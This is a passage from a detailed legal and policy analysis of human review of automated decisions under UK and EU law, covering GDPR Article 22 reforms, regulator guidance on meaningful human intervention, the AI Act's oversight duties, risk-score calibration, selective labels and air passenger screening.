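Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. This puts into statute a test that EU regulators had set out only in guidance. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

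One argument for the reform is that a ban on automated decisions gives companies a reason to pretend that a person decides, by having an employee approve the software's proposals without checking them. Under the new rules, a company can admit that software decides, and the customer gains a right to a proper review. Companies also no longer have to argue over whether a contract requires automation.

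However, the reform shifts much of the work of catching errors to the people affected. Many errors that an employee might have caught beforehand will come to light only if someone complains, and the Dutch survey suggests that many people won't. The organisation makes the first assessment of whether its own interest in automation outweighs the interests of those people. The stricter rule for sensitive data gives limited protection from discrimination, since ordinary data such as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Ministers could use their power over the definition to remove weakly supervised decisions from the safeguards, although they could equally use it to tighten the test.

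The UK definition of a decision may also turn out narrower than the EU's. In its draft guidance, the ICO excludes systems that merely apply a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. That example is hard to dispute, but a company could try the same argument for a rule that suspends every worker whose rating falls below 4.5, claiming that the manager who chose the number made the decision. The Dutch authority's broader definition would cover such a suspension. The argument might fail in the UK too, since a rating is an evaluation of a person, but the draft gives the company a basis for making it.

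The same Act changed the rules for British police forces, which previously could not make a significant decision by software alone unless another law required or authorised it. Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 now allow such decisions, with a restriction for sensitive data and safeguards like those in Article 22C. A force may withhold the safeguards where applying them would, for example, prejudice an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

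This last British rule deals with a problem that the EU directive leaves open. Someone under covert investigation can't ask for a review of a decision he doesn't know about, so the rule requires a review without a request. But the reviewer won't have his account of the facts, and nobody outside the force will see whether the review was thorough. An EU government could not copy the whole British model, because Article 11 still requires a law that authorises the decision.

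### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 is more modest. It would reverse the wording of Article 22's opening, so that a solely automated decision "may" take place, but only under one of the same three exceptions as now. The larger change is that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Article 22(3) would not change, so the customer would keep the right to human intervention.

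The dispute is about the word "necessary". Under the Article 29 Working Party's narrow reading, automation is not necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Employees can assess most loan applications, though more slowly, so a bank could almost never use this exception on that reading. The Commission's wording would settle the dispute in the bank's favour. It would also benefit customers who want an answer within seconds, and companies would no longer have to guess how many applications justify automation.

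Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for EDRi, opposes this in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, arguing that necessity would come to depend on how a company designs its service. A lender that promises instant loans can't keep the promise with human staff, so its own business model would justify the automation. The objection is serious because the company controls the facts that decide whether the exception applies. Requiring the company to show that the customer benefits from the speed would answer part of the objection.

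*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. This overstates the change in wording, because decisions outside the three exceptions would remain unlawful. In practice, though, many more decisions could fit the contract exception, and a human would intervene in those only on request.

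Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, notes that the Omnibus would not repeal the separate rules on human review in the EU's Platform Work Directive, but warns that weaker GDPR rights could still leave platform workers with less evidence to use in a dispute. The change to Article 22 alone would not have this effect, because a decision that became lawful would still be automated, and the worker could still ask about its logic. Her warning applies better to limits on access requests, through which Jason discovered the error in his case. Under the position that the Council of the EU agreed in October 2026, a controller could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate an abusive intention, for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. An honest request like Jason's should not count as excessive,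 but he might have to argue about his motives first.

The Commission's change to Article 22 may never become law, since the early Council draft that EDRi assessed appears to drop it. Summaries of the position that member states adopted in October, including the one in The Brussels Times, cover personal data, cookies, research and AI but do not mention automated decisions, which is consistent with the removal but does not prove it. Barczentewicz (2026) argues in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's general approach cuts the reform back and leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings created the need for it. His criticism would apply to Article 22 if the change is dropped, because regulators and courts would go on deciding what "necessary" means.

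The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also issued a joint opinion on the proposal, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the current ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Parliament could therefore still try to restore the Commission's wording in its talks with the Council.

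None of this would change the rule for the police. The full title of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May draft, lists every law the package would amend, and the Law Enforcement Directive is not among them.

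## What makes a reviewer qualified and a review meaningful

Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 11 of the LED defines a qualified reviewer. Data protection authorities have done so in guidance, starting from the brief statement in WP251 that a reviewer needs authority, competence and all the relevant data. Their guidance can be summarized as six conditions: the reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know the subject, know the software's limits, have the relevant information, have enough time and be free to disagree.

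The most detailed guidance is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March 2025 that covers human involvement under both laws. The draft consists mostly of questions for organisations to ask themselves, and the Dutch authority stresses that not all of them suit every process. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it has the same four parts as the draft, on people, technology, process and governance. Courts don't have to follow the guidance, but ignoring it is risky for an organisation because the same authority investigates complaints and imposes fines.

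Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published a shorter list of criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The British ICO lists five in its 2026 draft guidance. The three authorities agree on most points but differ on how far a reviewer must look beyond the software's own data.

### Power to change the outcome

The Spanish authority calls this condition "competence", meaning the legal power to act. In its example, a judge decides whether to grant a prisoner parole, and the report on the prisoner includes an algorithm's prediction of whether he will reoffend. A prison officer may know the prisoner well but can't change the prediction or the decision, so only the judge's involvement can count as human oversight.

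Some reviewers formally have this power but can't use it. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system. Software can also limit a reviewer's options, so an official who used to arrange a tailored solution may now have only "yes" and "no" to choose from.

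The reviewer must also be able to act in time. The AEPD warns that this may be impossible when a decision takes effect very quickly, for example when someone is about to board a flight. In the ICO's view, designing the software or merely entering the data doesn't count as involvement in a decision, so an organisation can't rely on people who only did that earlier work.

The Dutch authority adds that review tends to mean less when the reviewer sees only a finished result. It compares software that labels a pupil a "slacker" with software that gives a teacher several facts from which to draw a conclusion. With the label, the decision has more or less been made before anyone looks at it. The authority accepts that a thorough analysis can still be meaningful after the software has produced a label, which matters because many fraud and risk systems produce labels of this kind.

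### Knowledge of the subject and of the software

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject has no view of her own to compare with the output. The Dutch draft therefore includes the question of whether she could make the decision without the algorithm. An organisation can test this by having her decide some cases before she sees the output and then comparing her decisions with it, a method known as cognitive forcing. The AEPD applies the same idea to automated medical diagnosis, saying that the reviewer should be a specialist in the relevant field.

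But a good doctor or caseworker may know little about the software. The Dutch authority expects reviewers to have at least a general understanding of how it reaches its results. It suggests testing this in training by asking which inputs matter most, how the output changes if one of them changes, which groups the software flags more often, and how often it is wrong. Knowing how often it is wrong is especially important in fraud detection. In the earlier example of 100,000 benefit claims, only about one flag in twelve was right, and a caseworker who doesn't know this may treat every flag as probable fraud.

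The authority's reason for this condition is that a reviewer with no insight into the algorithm would have to redo the whole assessment to weigh its result. Redoing it would be slow, but it would produce a real human decision. Not understanding the software therefore does the most harm when the reviewer relies on the output to save time, which is usually why the organisation bought the software.

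The ICO appears to ask for more, since its reviewer must be trained and qualified to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". This is easy for a points-based scorecard but may not be for complex machine learning. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of consultation responses by the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that some organisations and experts consider meaningful intervention impossible where nobody can explain the algorithm in an understandable way. It also notes that techniques for explaining outputs exist.

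One person may not be able to master both the subject and the software. For such cases, the Dutch draft suggests a team in which the people who decide about individuals work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The draft also cites an Austrian administrative court ruling that controllers must train and instruct reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

### Facts the software did not have

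The Dutch authority takes "all the relevant data" to include information the algorithm never processed, such as what the person says about her own situation. It warns that the decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to decide which additional facts matter.

Two of its examples show what a person can add. Software might treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has merely misplaced a comma, which a human would quickly recognise. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's home address is protected. The reviewer can see the misplaced comma on the form, but to find out why an address is missing, she may have to contact the person. She therefore needs permission to do so and a way to enter the answer.

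Asking for more information can distress or burden the person, and data protection law limits what an organisation may collect, particularly sensitive data. The Dutch authority wants training to cover when further investigation is useful and what the alternatives are.

The British draft is less demanding on this condition. Its criterion refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", so a reviewer could satisfy it by checking the software's own inputs. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful human involvement. In a similar example in the Dutch draft, a warehouse worker is flagged for clocking in later than colleagues, but the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who checked only the clocking-in data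 would confirm that the worker was late and miss the reason. The British criteria are not exhaustive, so the ICO could still expect the manager to ask why the employee was late, but its example doesn't require this.

The Spanish criteria are the broadest. The reviewer must be able to find out how the organisation collected the input data, what context the system ignored, what the system can and cannot do, and any other facts she considers necessary.

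More information does not always improve a review, because algorithms may use hundreds or thousands of data points, more than anyone can take in. How the software presents its output also affects the review. A risk score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what produced it or how other people score, and showing a score in red suggests guilt. If a reviewer sees the label "potential fraudster" first, it will influence how she reads everything after it. Even alphabetical order can have an effect, because a reviewer who works from the top of a list may investigate people in Amsterdam more often than people in Zoetermeer.

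### The risk of human bias

The freedom to consider other facts also allows the reviewer's prejudices to influence the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that people may have biases that an algorithm lacks, may judge some variables less accurately and may struggle to weigh many factors at once. It also concedes that removing human bias may, in some cases, be an argument for using an algorithm instead.

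Respondents to the Dutch consultation described a combination of the two problems, which they called selective automation bias. A reviewer follows the algorithm for one group and relies on her own judgement for another. For example, a caseworker might phone claimants with Dutch-sounding names to ask about an empty field but pass everyone else's file on as suspicious. She would be using her discretion as the guidance encourages, and her handling of each file would look reasonable on its own.

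This is one reason the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes. The six conditions allow a reviewer to correct the software, but they don't guarantee that her corrections will be right or fair.

### Enough time

No authority sets a minimum number of minutes for a review. The Dutch authority says the right amount of time depends on context and that decisions with less serious consequences may need less. It advises organisations to go through the process with their reviewers to find out how long a decision takes, and it is wary of daily quotas and commercial targets.

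The AEPD gives the extreme example of a well-qualified person who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. She must read 21 pages a minute, and her other duties may leave even less time. An organisation could calculate this before assigning anyone to the job.

None of the five British criteria covers how much time the reviewer has. Enough time is arguably an implicit requirement, since an employee with ten seconds per case could hardly "assess and review" anything, but a company that reads the list literally might overlook it. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved, and that record could show how long each review took.

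Without records, an organisation may be unable to prove that its reviews were meaningful. The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) had this problem with its selection software. It reported that the data protection authority had raised three serious concerns, one of which was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the authority asked for a plan to meet its conditions for selection software, including the one on human involvement (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

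### Freedom to disagree

A reviewer who has the power to reject an output may still avoid using that power. The Dutch draft takes an example from research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska on Polish job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles. According to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool also warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely departed from the algorithm's results.

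In Poland, employees took a risk only when they disagreed with the system. If an employee has to explain herself when she rejects a result but not when she accepts one, accepting is the safer choice even when she has doubts. Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should be able to justify both decisions, which would reduce this imbalance if organisations asked for reasons in both cases.

Reviewers can also face financial pressure. The Dutch authority describes a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The Spanish authority mentions organisations that limit how many automated decisions staff may dispute, or that discourage doubts about a system because they have invested in it.

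Organisations need to check their reviewers' work, since some reviewers will make poor decisions. The Dutch authority wants controllers to check the quality of reviews without punishing reviewers for mistakes, and it admits that monitoring can make people reluctant to question an algorithm. Respondents to its consultation also worried that individual reviewers would be blamed for errors caused by the organisation's broader choices. A caseworker who expects to be blamed for missing a fraud, but not for wrongly stopping a benefit, has a reason to agree with the software.

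### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts part of this into binding law for high-risk systems, dividing the work between two parties. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. *Article 14* lists in its fourth paragraph what the system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
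- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The next paragraph adds a rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers much of what the data protection authorities ask for, although it doesn't expressly mention time or pressure. A deployer that allows its staff only a few seconds per case could hardly claim to give them the necessary support, but no court has yet decided the point.

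Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, yet the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They fear that providers will try to meet the duty just by adding a warning to the instructions. They argue that Article 14 requires measures that work, and that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. Enforcement would still be difficult, because one wrong decision seldom proves that the reviewer relied too much on the software. They suggest that experts could instead examine the conditions of the review, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

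None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act also has a grace period for some systems already on the market.

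The duties on design and staffing also differ in kind from Article 22, because an organisation can breach them before its software has decided anything about anyone. Article 22 concerns the decision about a particular person. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) illustrate the difference by comparing a person who must approve each decision to a gate, and a supervisor who can intervene in an otherwise automatic process to a switch. They argue that under the wording of Article 22 it matters only whether a person was present, while under Article 14 of the AI Act it matters whether the supervisor was effective, so a capable supervisor may protect people better than an employee who approves everything.

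This is a fair criticism of the wording, but regulators and the Amsterdam appeal court have already said that a human's mere presence is not enough. Baum and Laux's more useful warning is against having one employee both approve individual files and review the overall pattern. Someone who has to approve each file to keep the work moving is part of the process and may be too close to notice that it is going wrong. Baum and Laux propose that someone further from the daily work review the overall pattern.

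### A benefit-fraud flag reviewed in four minutes

Suppose a benefits agency's software flags a claimant for fraud because she misplaced a comma on her form, which shows monthly earnings of €12,500 instead of €1,250. The software will suspend her benefit the next morning unless someone closes the file. An experienced benefits caseworker has four minutes to review it. The caseworker can add a comment, but only her team leader can close the file.

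The caseworker clearly knows the subject. She sees that nobody with such a salary would have claimed this benefit and writes that the amount is a typing error. But her comment changes nothing by itself, so she doesn't meet the condition of authority, and her expertise can't make up for that. She is in the same position as the prison officer in the Spanish example. If the team leader reads her comment and decides before morning, he is the reviewer, and the other conditions apply to him. If he doesn't decide by then, the suspension is a solely automated decision, even though an expert examined the file and reached the right answer.

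She won't have learned from years of handling claims how often the software's flags are wrong or whether it checks for typing errors. She didn't need to know these limits to spot this mistake, but she would need to know them to judge a less obvious flag, such as one based on an unusual pattern of bank deposits.

The caseworker also had enough information, because the error was visible on the form. If the claimant had received a large deposit as a loan from her sister, the caseworker would have had to ask about it. Four minutes is enough to notice a misplaced comma but probably not to reach a claimant by phone, hear her explanation and check a document. Working at that pace without breaks, the caseworker would also get through 120 files in an eight-hour day and would probably become less attentive.

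Whether the reviewer is free from pressure depends on what happens to her comments. If the team leader asks her to defend every disagreement but never asks about the files she passes on, she will learn to comment less. Her lack of power makes this worse, because she would be taking a risk for a comment that may have no effect.

The agency could improve the review by letting the reviewer close files herself and delay a suspension while she contacts the claimant. Four minutes might then be enough for the simple files, and she could spend longer on the rest. If she could close files but not delay suspensions, she could help the claimant with the misplaced comma but not the one with the loan.

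If the software counts as high-risk, the agency will also have to comply with Article 26(2) from December 2027, subject to the grace period. Assigning oversight to a caseworker who can't close a file would be hard to reconcile with its requirement of "necessary authority". The supplier might not be at fault, because it may have built a button that closes the file, which the agency then reserved for team leaders.

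## What can be checked in one case and what shows only across many

A case-level check examines one output about one person, while a system-level check measures how a system performs over many people, with or without its reviewers. The caseworker who notices a misplaced comma has found that one flag is wrong, but she can't tell from that file how many of the agency's other flags are wrong, however long she studies it. A qualified reviewer can do case-level checks well, but system-level checks require records of many cases and of what happened afterwards, which she usually doesn't have.

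### What a reviewer can check in one file

The most basic check is whether the data are correct and belong to this person. Two people can share a name and a date of birth, and an old address can stay in a database for years. The reviewer needs something to compare the data with, such as a passport or a payslip. Comparing Jason's calculated income with his payslips would have shown that the housing software's figure was wrong.

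If the controller has stated a rule, the reviewer can apply it again by hand. If a bank's cutoff is a score of 600, it should have refused an applicant who scored 590 and accepted one who scored 610. If the score comes from a simple scorecard, the reviewer can also add up the points herself. If it comes from an opaque model, she can confirm that 590 is less than 600 but cannot check the 590 itself.

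She can also look for a fact missing from the data that changes the assessment, such as the loan from a sister that looked like undeclared income. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that welfare software alert a person when a case is unclear, for example when income records conflict with declared income. This would direct reviewers to many of the files where a missing fact could matter. But software can only detect conflicts within the data it holds, so it wouldn't flag a file whose data are consistent but wrong.

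Finally, the reviewer can check whether the case meets the legal test for acting. For example, a law might let an agency stop a benefit only if the claimant knowingly gave false information. An accurate flag for undeclared income doesn't establish what the claimant knew. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Jorgensen (2021) suggests a further standard for decisions that harm someone. The decision-maker's confidence should be both high and resilient, meaning that few new facts could bring it below the required level. A suspicion that one phone call could dispel is not resilient, and the reviewer can find this out by making the call.

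Even the legal test can require information from outside the case file. An official deciding whether there are good grounds for suspicion needs to know how strongly a flag supports that suspicion, which depends on how often such flags are right.

### What no single file shows

| Question | What one file contains | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a "70% risk" really 70%? | The score and perhaps, later, one outcome | Outcomes for many people with that score |
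| How often is the system wrong? | One output, right or wrong | Outcomes for people it flagged and people it didn't |
| Is it wrong more often for some groups? | One person, who belongs to several groups | Error rates for each group |
| Has it become less accurate? | One case from one moment | The same measurements, repeated over time |
| Does a correlated factor have any bearing on this person? | Confirmation that the factor is present | Many cases, to see whether the correlation holds; other evidence about this person |

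An automated tool can be wrong much more often than its labels suggest. Courts in several American states use a risk tool called COMPAS for decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Jorgensen cites an independent audit in which only 20% of the people COMPAS classed as highly likely to be rearrested for a violent crime were rearrested for one. A judge with one such file would see the same label whether the true rate was 20% or 80%.

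A reviewer who handles hundreds of flags may notice that half of them concern people born abroad. This could mean that the software wrongly flags immigrants more often, or only that half of all claimants were born abroad. To find out, she would need to know how many honest claimants in each group the software didn't flag, but she never sees those files. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests giving the reviewer some randomly chosen cases that the algorithm didn't select, mainly so that she can't trust it blindly.

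A model's accuracy can also drift as the world changes after developers build it. If rents in a city double, fraud software trained on older bank records may start to treat ordinary rent payments as suspicious. Each new flag would look as plausible as the old ones. In Durham, the drop in HART's measured accuracy showed only when someone compared many forecasts with what the suspects later did.

Correlated factors are even harder to check. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a common view among developers that a factor can be useful for prediction without causing the outcome. A postcode might predict rearrest because police patrol the area heavily and so arrest more of its residents. A custody officer can confirm that the suspect lives there but can't confirm whether living there makes him more likely to offend. Jorgensen describes a risk score as how often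 something happened among other people with similar recorded features. The officer might learn something about the suspect that makes the postcode irrelevant, but would have to look for it outside the score.

### Why one outcome does not refute a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens among people with that score. For example, 70% of suspects with a score of 70% should go on to reoffend. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r, where s(X) is the score of person X, r is any value the score can take, and Y = 1 means that the event happens.

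A score can rank people correctly without being calibrated, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) points out for medical risk scores. If a developer halved every score in a calibrated system for predicting reoffending, the ranking would stay the same, but 70% of the people scored at 35% would reoffend. A calibrated score may also be useless. If one claimant in a thousand commits fraud, a system that scores every claimant at 0.1% is calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the fraud.

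A single case can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose an officer reads "70% risk" and the suspect never reoffends. That is consistent with the forecast, which implied that three in ten such people would not reoffend. If he had reoffended, that wouldn't have confirmed the forecast either, because he might have done so if his risk had been 50%. Even ten cases provide weak evidence, because if 70% is right, five or fewer out of ten people will still reoffend about 15% of the time by chance. With 100 people, 50 or fewer would reoffend less than once in 10,000 times, so that result would be strong evidence that the score is too high.

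Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration concerns how many events will happen, not which ones. In Höltgen's view, a good record still gives some reason to rely on a single prediction, but it would be too optimistic to expect calibration over a few grave decisions. The same limit applies to the confidence scores that the EDPS wants systems to show their operators. A reviewer cannot know that "95% confident" means right 95% of the time until someone has checked many cases.

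Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that the probability of an event that happens only once is unknowable. In their example, it rains on half of all days. The weather records would look the same whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or rain was certain on half the days and impossible on the others.

*On Individual Risk* (2014) distinguishes between starting with the rate in a group and applying it to a person, and starting with forecasts about individuals and testing them on groups. The first approach requires choosing a group. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Höltgen presumes that the number came from data on women with the same genetic mutation, and notes that different doctors may use different categories.

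The same difficulty, known as the reference class problem, affects risk scores. Suppose 1,000 suspects score 70% and 700 of them reoffend, so the score is calibrated for the whole group. Of the 200 who have a steady job, 90 reoffend, which is 45%. Of the other 800, 610 reoffend, which is about 76%. An officer who knows these figures might reasonably lower his estimate for a suspect with a job. But the suspect may also be young or have several convictions, and each further fact puts him in a smaller group with a different rate. Eventually the group is too small to measure its rate reliably.

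For this reason Hu rejects the common claim that a score "means the same thing" for everyone once it is calibrated within, say, each racial group. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them. Calibration by race is still worth measuring, since its absence shows that the scores are less reliable for some people, but the officer can't use it to work out what 70% means for the suspect in front of him.

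Two equally accurate models can also give the same person very different scores. Roth and colleagues show that data can resolve most of these disagreements. An analyst finds a large group for which the models predict different average outcomes, measures the actual average, and corrects a model whose prediction was wrong. After enough rounds, the models agree about nearly everyone. For the few people on whom the models still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts or using whichever score favours the person. A controller could use this method to decide which files a reviewer should spend the most time on.

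### Why reviewers seldom learn whether they were right

A reviewer's own decisions determine which outcomes she sees, which limits what she can learn from experience about how reliable the flags are. If she dismisses a fraud flag, nobody investigates, and she doesn't find out whether the claimant was cheating. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. In the paper's example, a court can observe whether a defendant comes back for his hearing only if the judge has released him.

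In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to use past applications to compare software with its loan officers. The repayment record showed who was right when an officer had granted a loan that the software would have refused, but there was no record when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have granted.

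Loan officers therefore get one-sided feedback. They hear about borrowers who default but not about refused applicants who would have repaid, so experience tends to make them stricter. D'Amour notes that the visible errors mostly cost the lender money, while the hidden ones mostly harm applicants. In a fraud office, feedback can have the opposite effect. Investigators may tell a caseworker that a claimant she referred was honest, but she doesn't hear about the frauds she dismissed.

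The same gap can affect the next version of the software. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) warn in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* that systems built on past bail decisions risk introducing bias and reinforcing feedback loops. For example, if developers assume that every defendant a judge kept in custody would have absconded, the new model will learn to recommend custody for similar people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem well beyond criminal justice, especially where a decision screens people in or out.

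An experiment can provide some of the missing information. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge could demand cash bail or release the defendant without a deposit.

Suppose, for example, that each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, the judge demands bail from 300 and releases 700 without bail, of whom 140 commit a new offence. With the tool, the judge demands bail from 320 and releases 680 without bail, of whom 130 offend. Because the cases are divided at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without bail. The judge therefore demands bail from about ten more of these people with the tool. The judge demands bail from 20 more people in total,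 so the other ten or so would not have offended.

The comparison shows how the tool changed the number of errors, but not how many errors there were. Nobody can tell from these numbers how many of the 320 would have stayed out of trouble. The method also assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might change how they behave. (In the real trial, the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.)

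### How much accuracy a review can add

In the earlier example of a benefits office with 100 frauds among 100,000 claims, the software raised 90 true flags and 999 false ones. A reviewer looks at all 1,089 flags and decides which to pass on for investigation. How much she raises the share of true flags depends on how well she can tell them from the false ones.

| Who looks at the flags | True flags passed on | False flags passed on | Share that are right |
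|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| A reviewer with independent evidence, who passes 90% of true and 10% of false flags | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| A reviewer who sees only the software's data, and passes 90% of true and 50% of false flags | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 45 | 500 | 8% |

Before the review, the odds that a flag is right are 90 to 999. The reviewer with independent evidence is nine times as likely to uphold a true flag as a false one, so she multiplies those odds by nine. The reviewer who sees only the software's data multiplies them by 1.8. Tossing a coin leaves the odds unchanged, although it would spare about 500 honest people an investigation and produce a high override rate of 50%.

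So a review makes the flags more accurate mainly by adding information the software didn't have. Rereading the same data can help a little, because the reviewer may notice a misplaced comma or something else the software handled badly. But if the software has already made good use of the data, there is little left for her to find, and 14% may be too high.

The additional evidence also has to be independent of whatever caused the software's error. Suppose the software flags a claimant because a population register lists her as living with a partner. A caseworker who confirms this by checking the same register will repeat any mistake in it. A home visit or a recent tenancy agreement would be a better check.

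Even the better reviewer flags more honest claimants than dishonest ones, so if the agency suspended benefits based on her review alone, most of the suspensions would be mistakes. A second, equally good reviewer with further independent evidence would raise the share of correct flags to about 88%, with 73 true flags and ten false ones. The software and the two reviewers would each have missed some of the original 100 frauds, 27 in total. A second reviewer who reread the first one's notes would add much less.

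Neither reviewer can tell from her own files which row of the table she belongs in. Every file she forwards looks suspicious to her, so she might feel as sure of her judgement at 14% as at 45%. To find the percentage, someone has to test her decisions against cases with known answers.

### Individual justice

There are reasons besides accuracy to want a person to decide. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses individual justice, the ideal that people deserve an assessment of their own qualities and circumstances rather than a generalisation about people like them. A model can't provide this because it gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, however many it uses. A person can look at other information and consider mitigating circumstances.

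Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites this work in saying that Article 22 implies cooperation between algorithms, which reflect general patterns, and reviewers, who pay attention to the circumstances of the case.

Suppose two benefit claimants each report a new job three weeks late. Their data are identical, so software will treat them alike. A caseworker who phones them learns that one was in hospital and the other forgot, and she may penalise only the one who forgot.

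One objection is that people generalise too. The caseworker believes the hospital story because she knows what hospital letters look like and has met many claimants who told the truth. Without that experience, she couldn't conclude anything from what the claimant tells her. Jorgensen also doubts that respecting people requires treating each one as a completely new case. In her view, the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical prediction in criminal law, provided the state can justify the resulting burdens to each person who bears them. She requires that people can know and control the predictive factors, and that benefits to the same people outweigh any unavoidable extra burdens. A human hunch about someone's neighbourhood could fail these conditions as easily as a model's prediction could.

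The objection shows that human judgment also involves generalisation, but a weaker version of Binns's argument still holds. The caseworker can ask about things that nobody chose in advance as inputs. She can also decide whether what she learns is a good excuse, which is a different task from prediction. Everyone agrees that the report was late, and she has to decide whether it would be fair to penalise someone who was in hospital. Data on other claimants might show how often people report late after a hospital stay, but not whether the penalty would be fair.

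Binns also recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that some people may get more of it than others. The caseworker in the earlier example, who phoned only claimants with Dutch-sounding names, gave individual justice only to them. Someone would have to compare many of her cases to discover this pattern.

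## Human review of air passenger matches

Airlines create a passenger name record (PNR) for every booking. It can include the traveller's name, contact details, itinerary, payment method, seat, baggage and companions. Airlines collect this information for their own business, but the EU's 2016 PNR Directive also requires them to send it to the authorities for every flight into or out of the EU. Software screens all the passengers for possible links to terrorism or serious crime, and an official then reviews each person it flags.

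In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the automated screening of air passengers, even though officials had rejected most of the software's matches. It did so largely because officials must check every match before anyone acts on it.

### How a booking becomes a match

Each member state has a passenger information unit, usually part of the police, which receives the records 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. The unit can compare them with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, or run them against "pre-determined criteria", which are rules that describe a suspicious way of travelling. The criteria are meant to find people the police don't already know about. Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), an article by the legal scholar Janneke Gerards, quotes the European Commission's example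 of a passenger on a route common in drug trafficking who bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash.

An automated result is called a hit. Under Article 6 of the directive, someone at the unit must review each hit individually "by non-automated means" before passing the passenger's data to the police or another competent authority. Article 7(6) forbids that authority to take a decision with serious consequences based only on the automated processing. This ban is stricter than Article 11 of the LED because it has no exception for decisions authorised by law.

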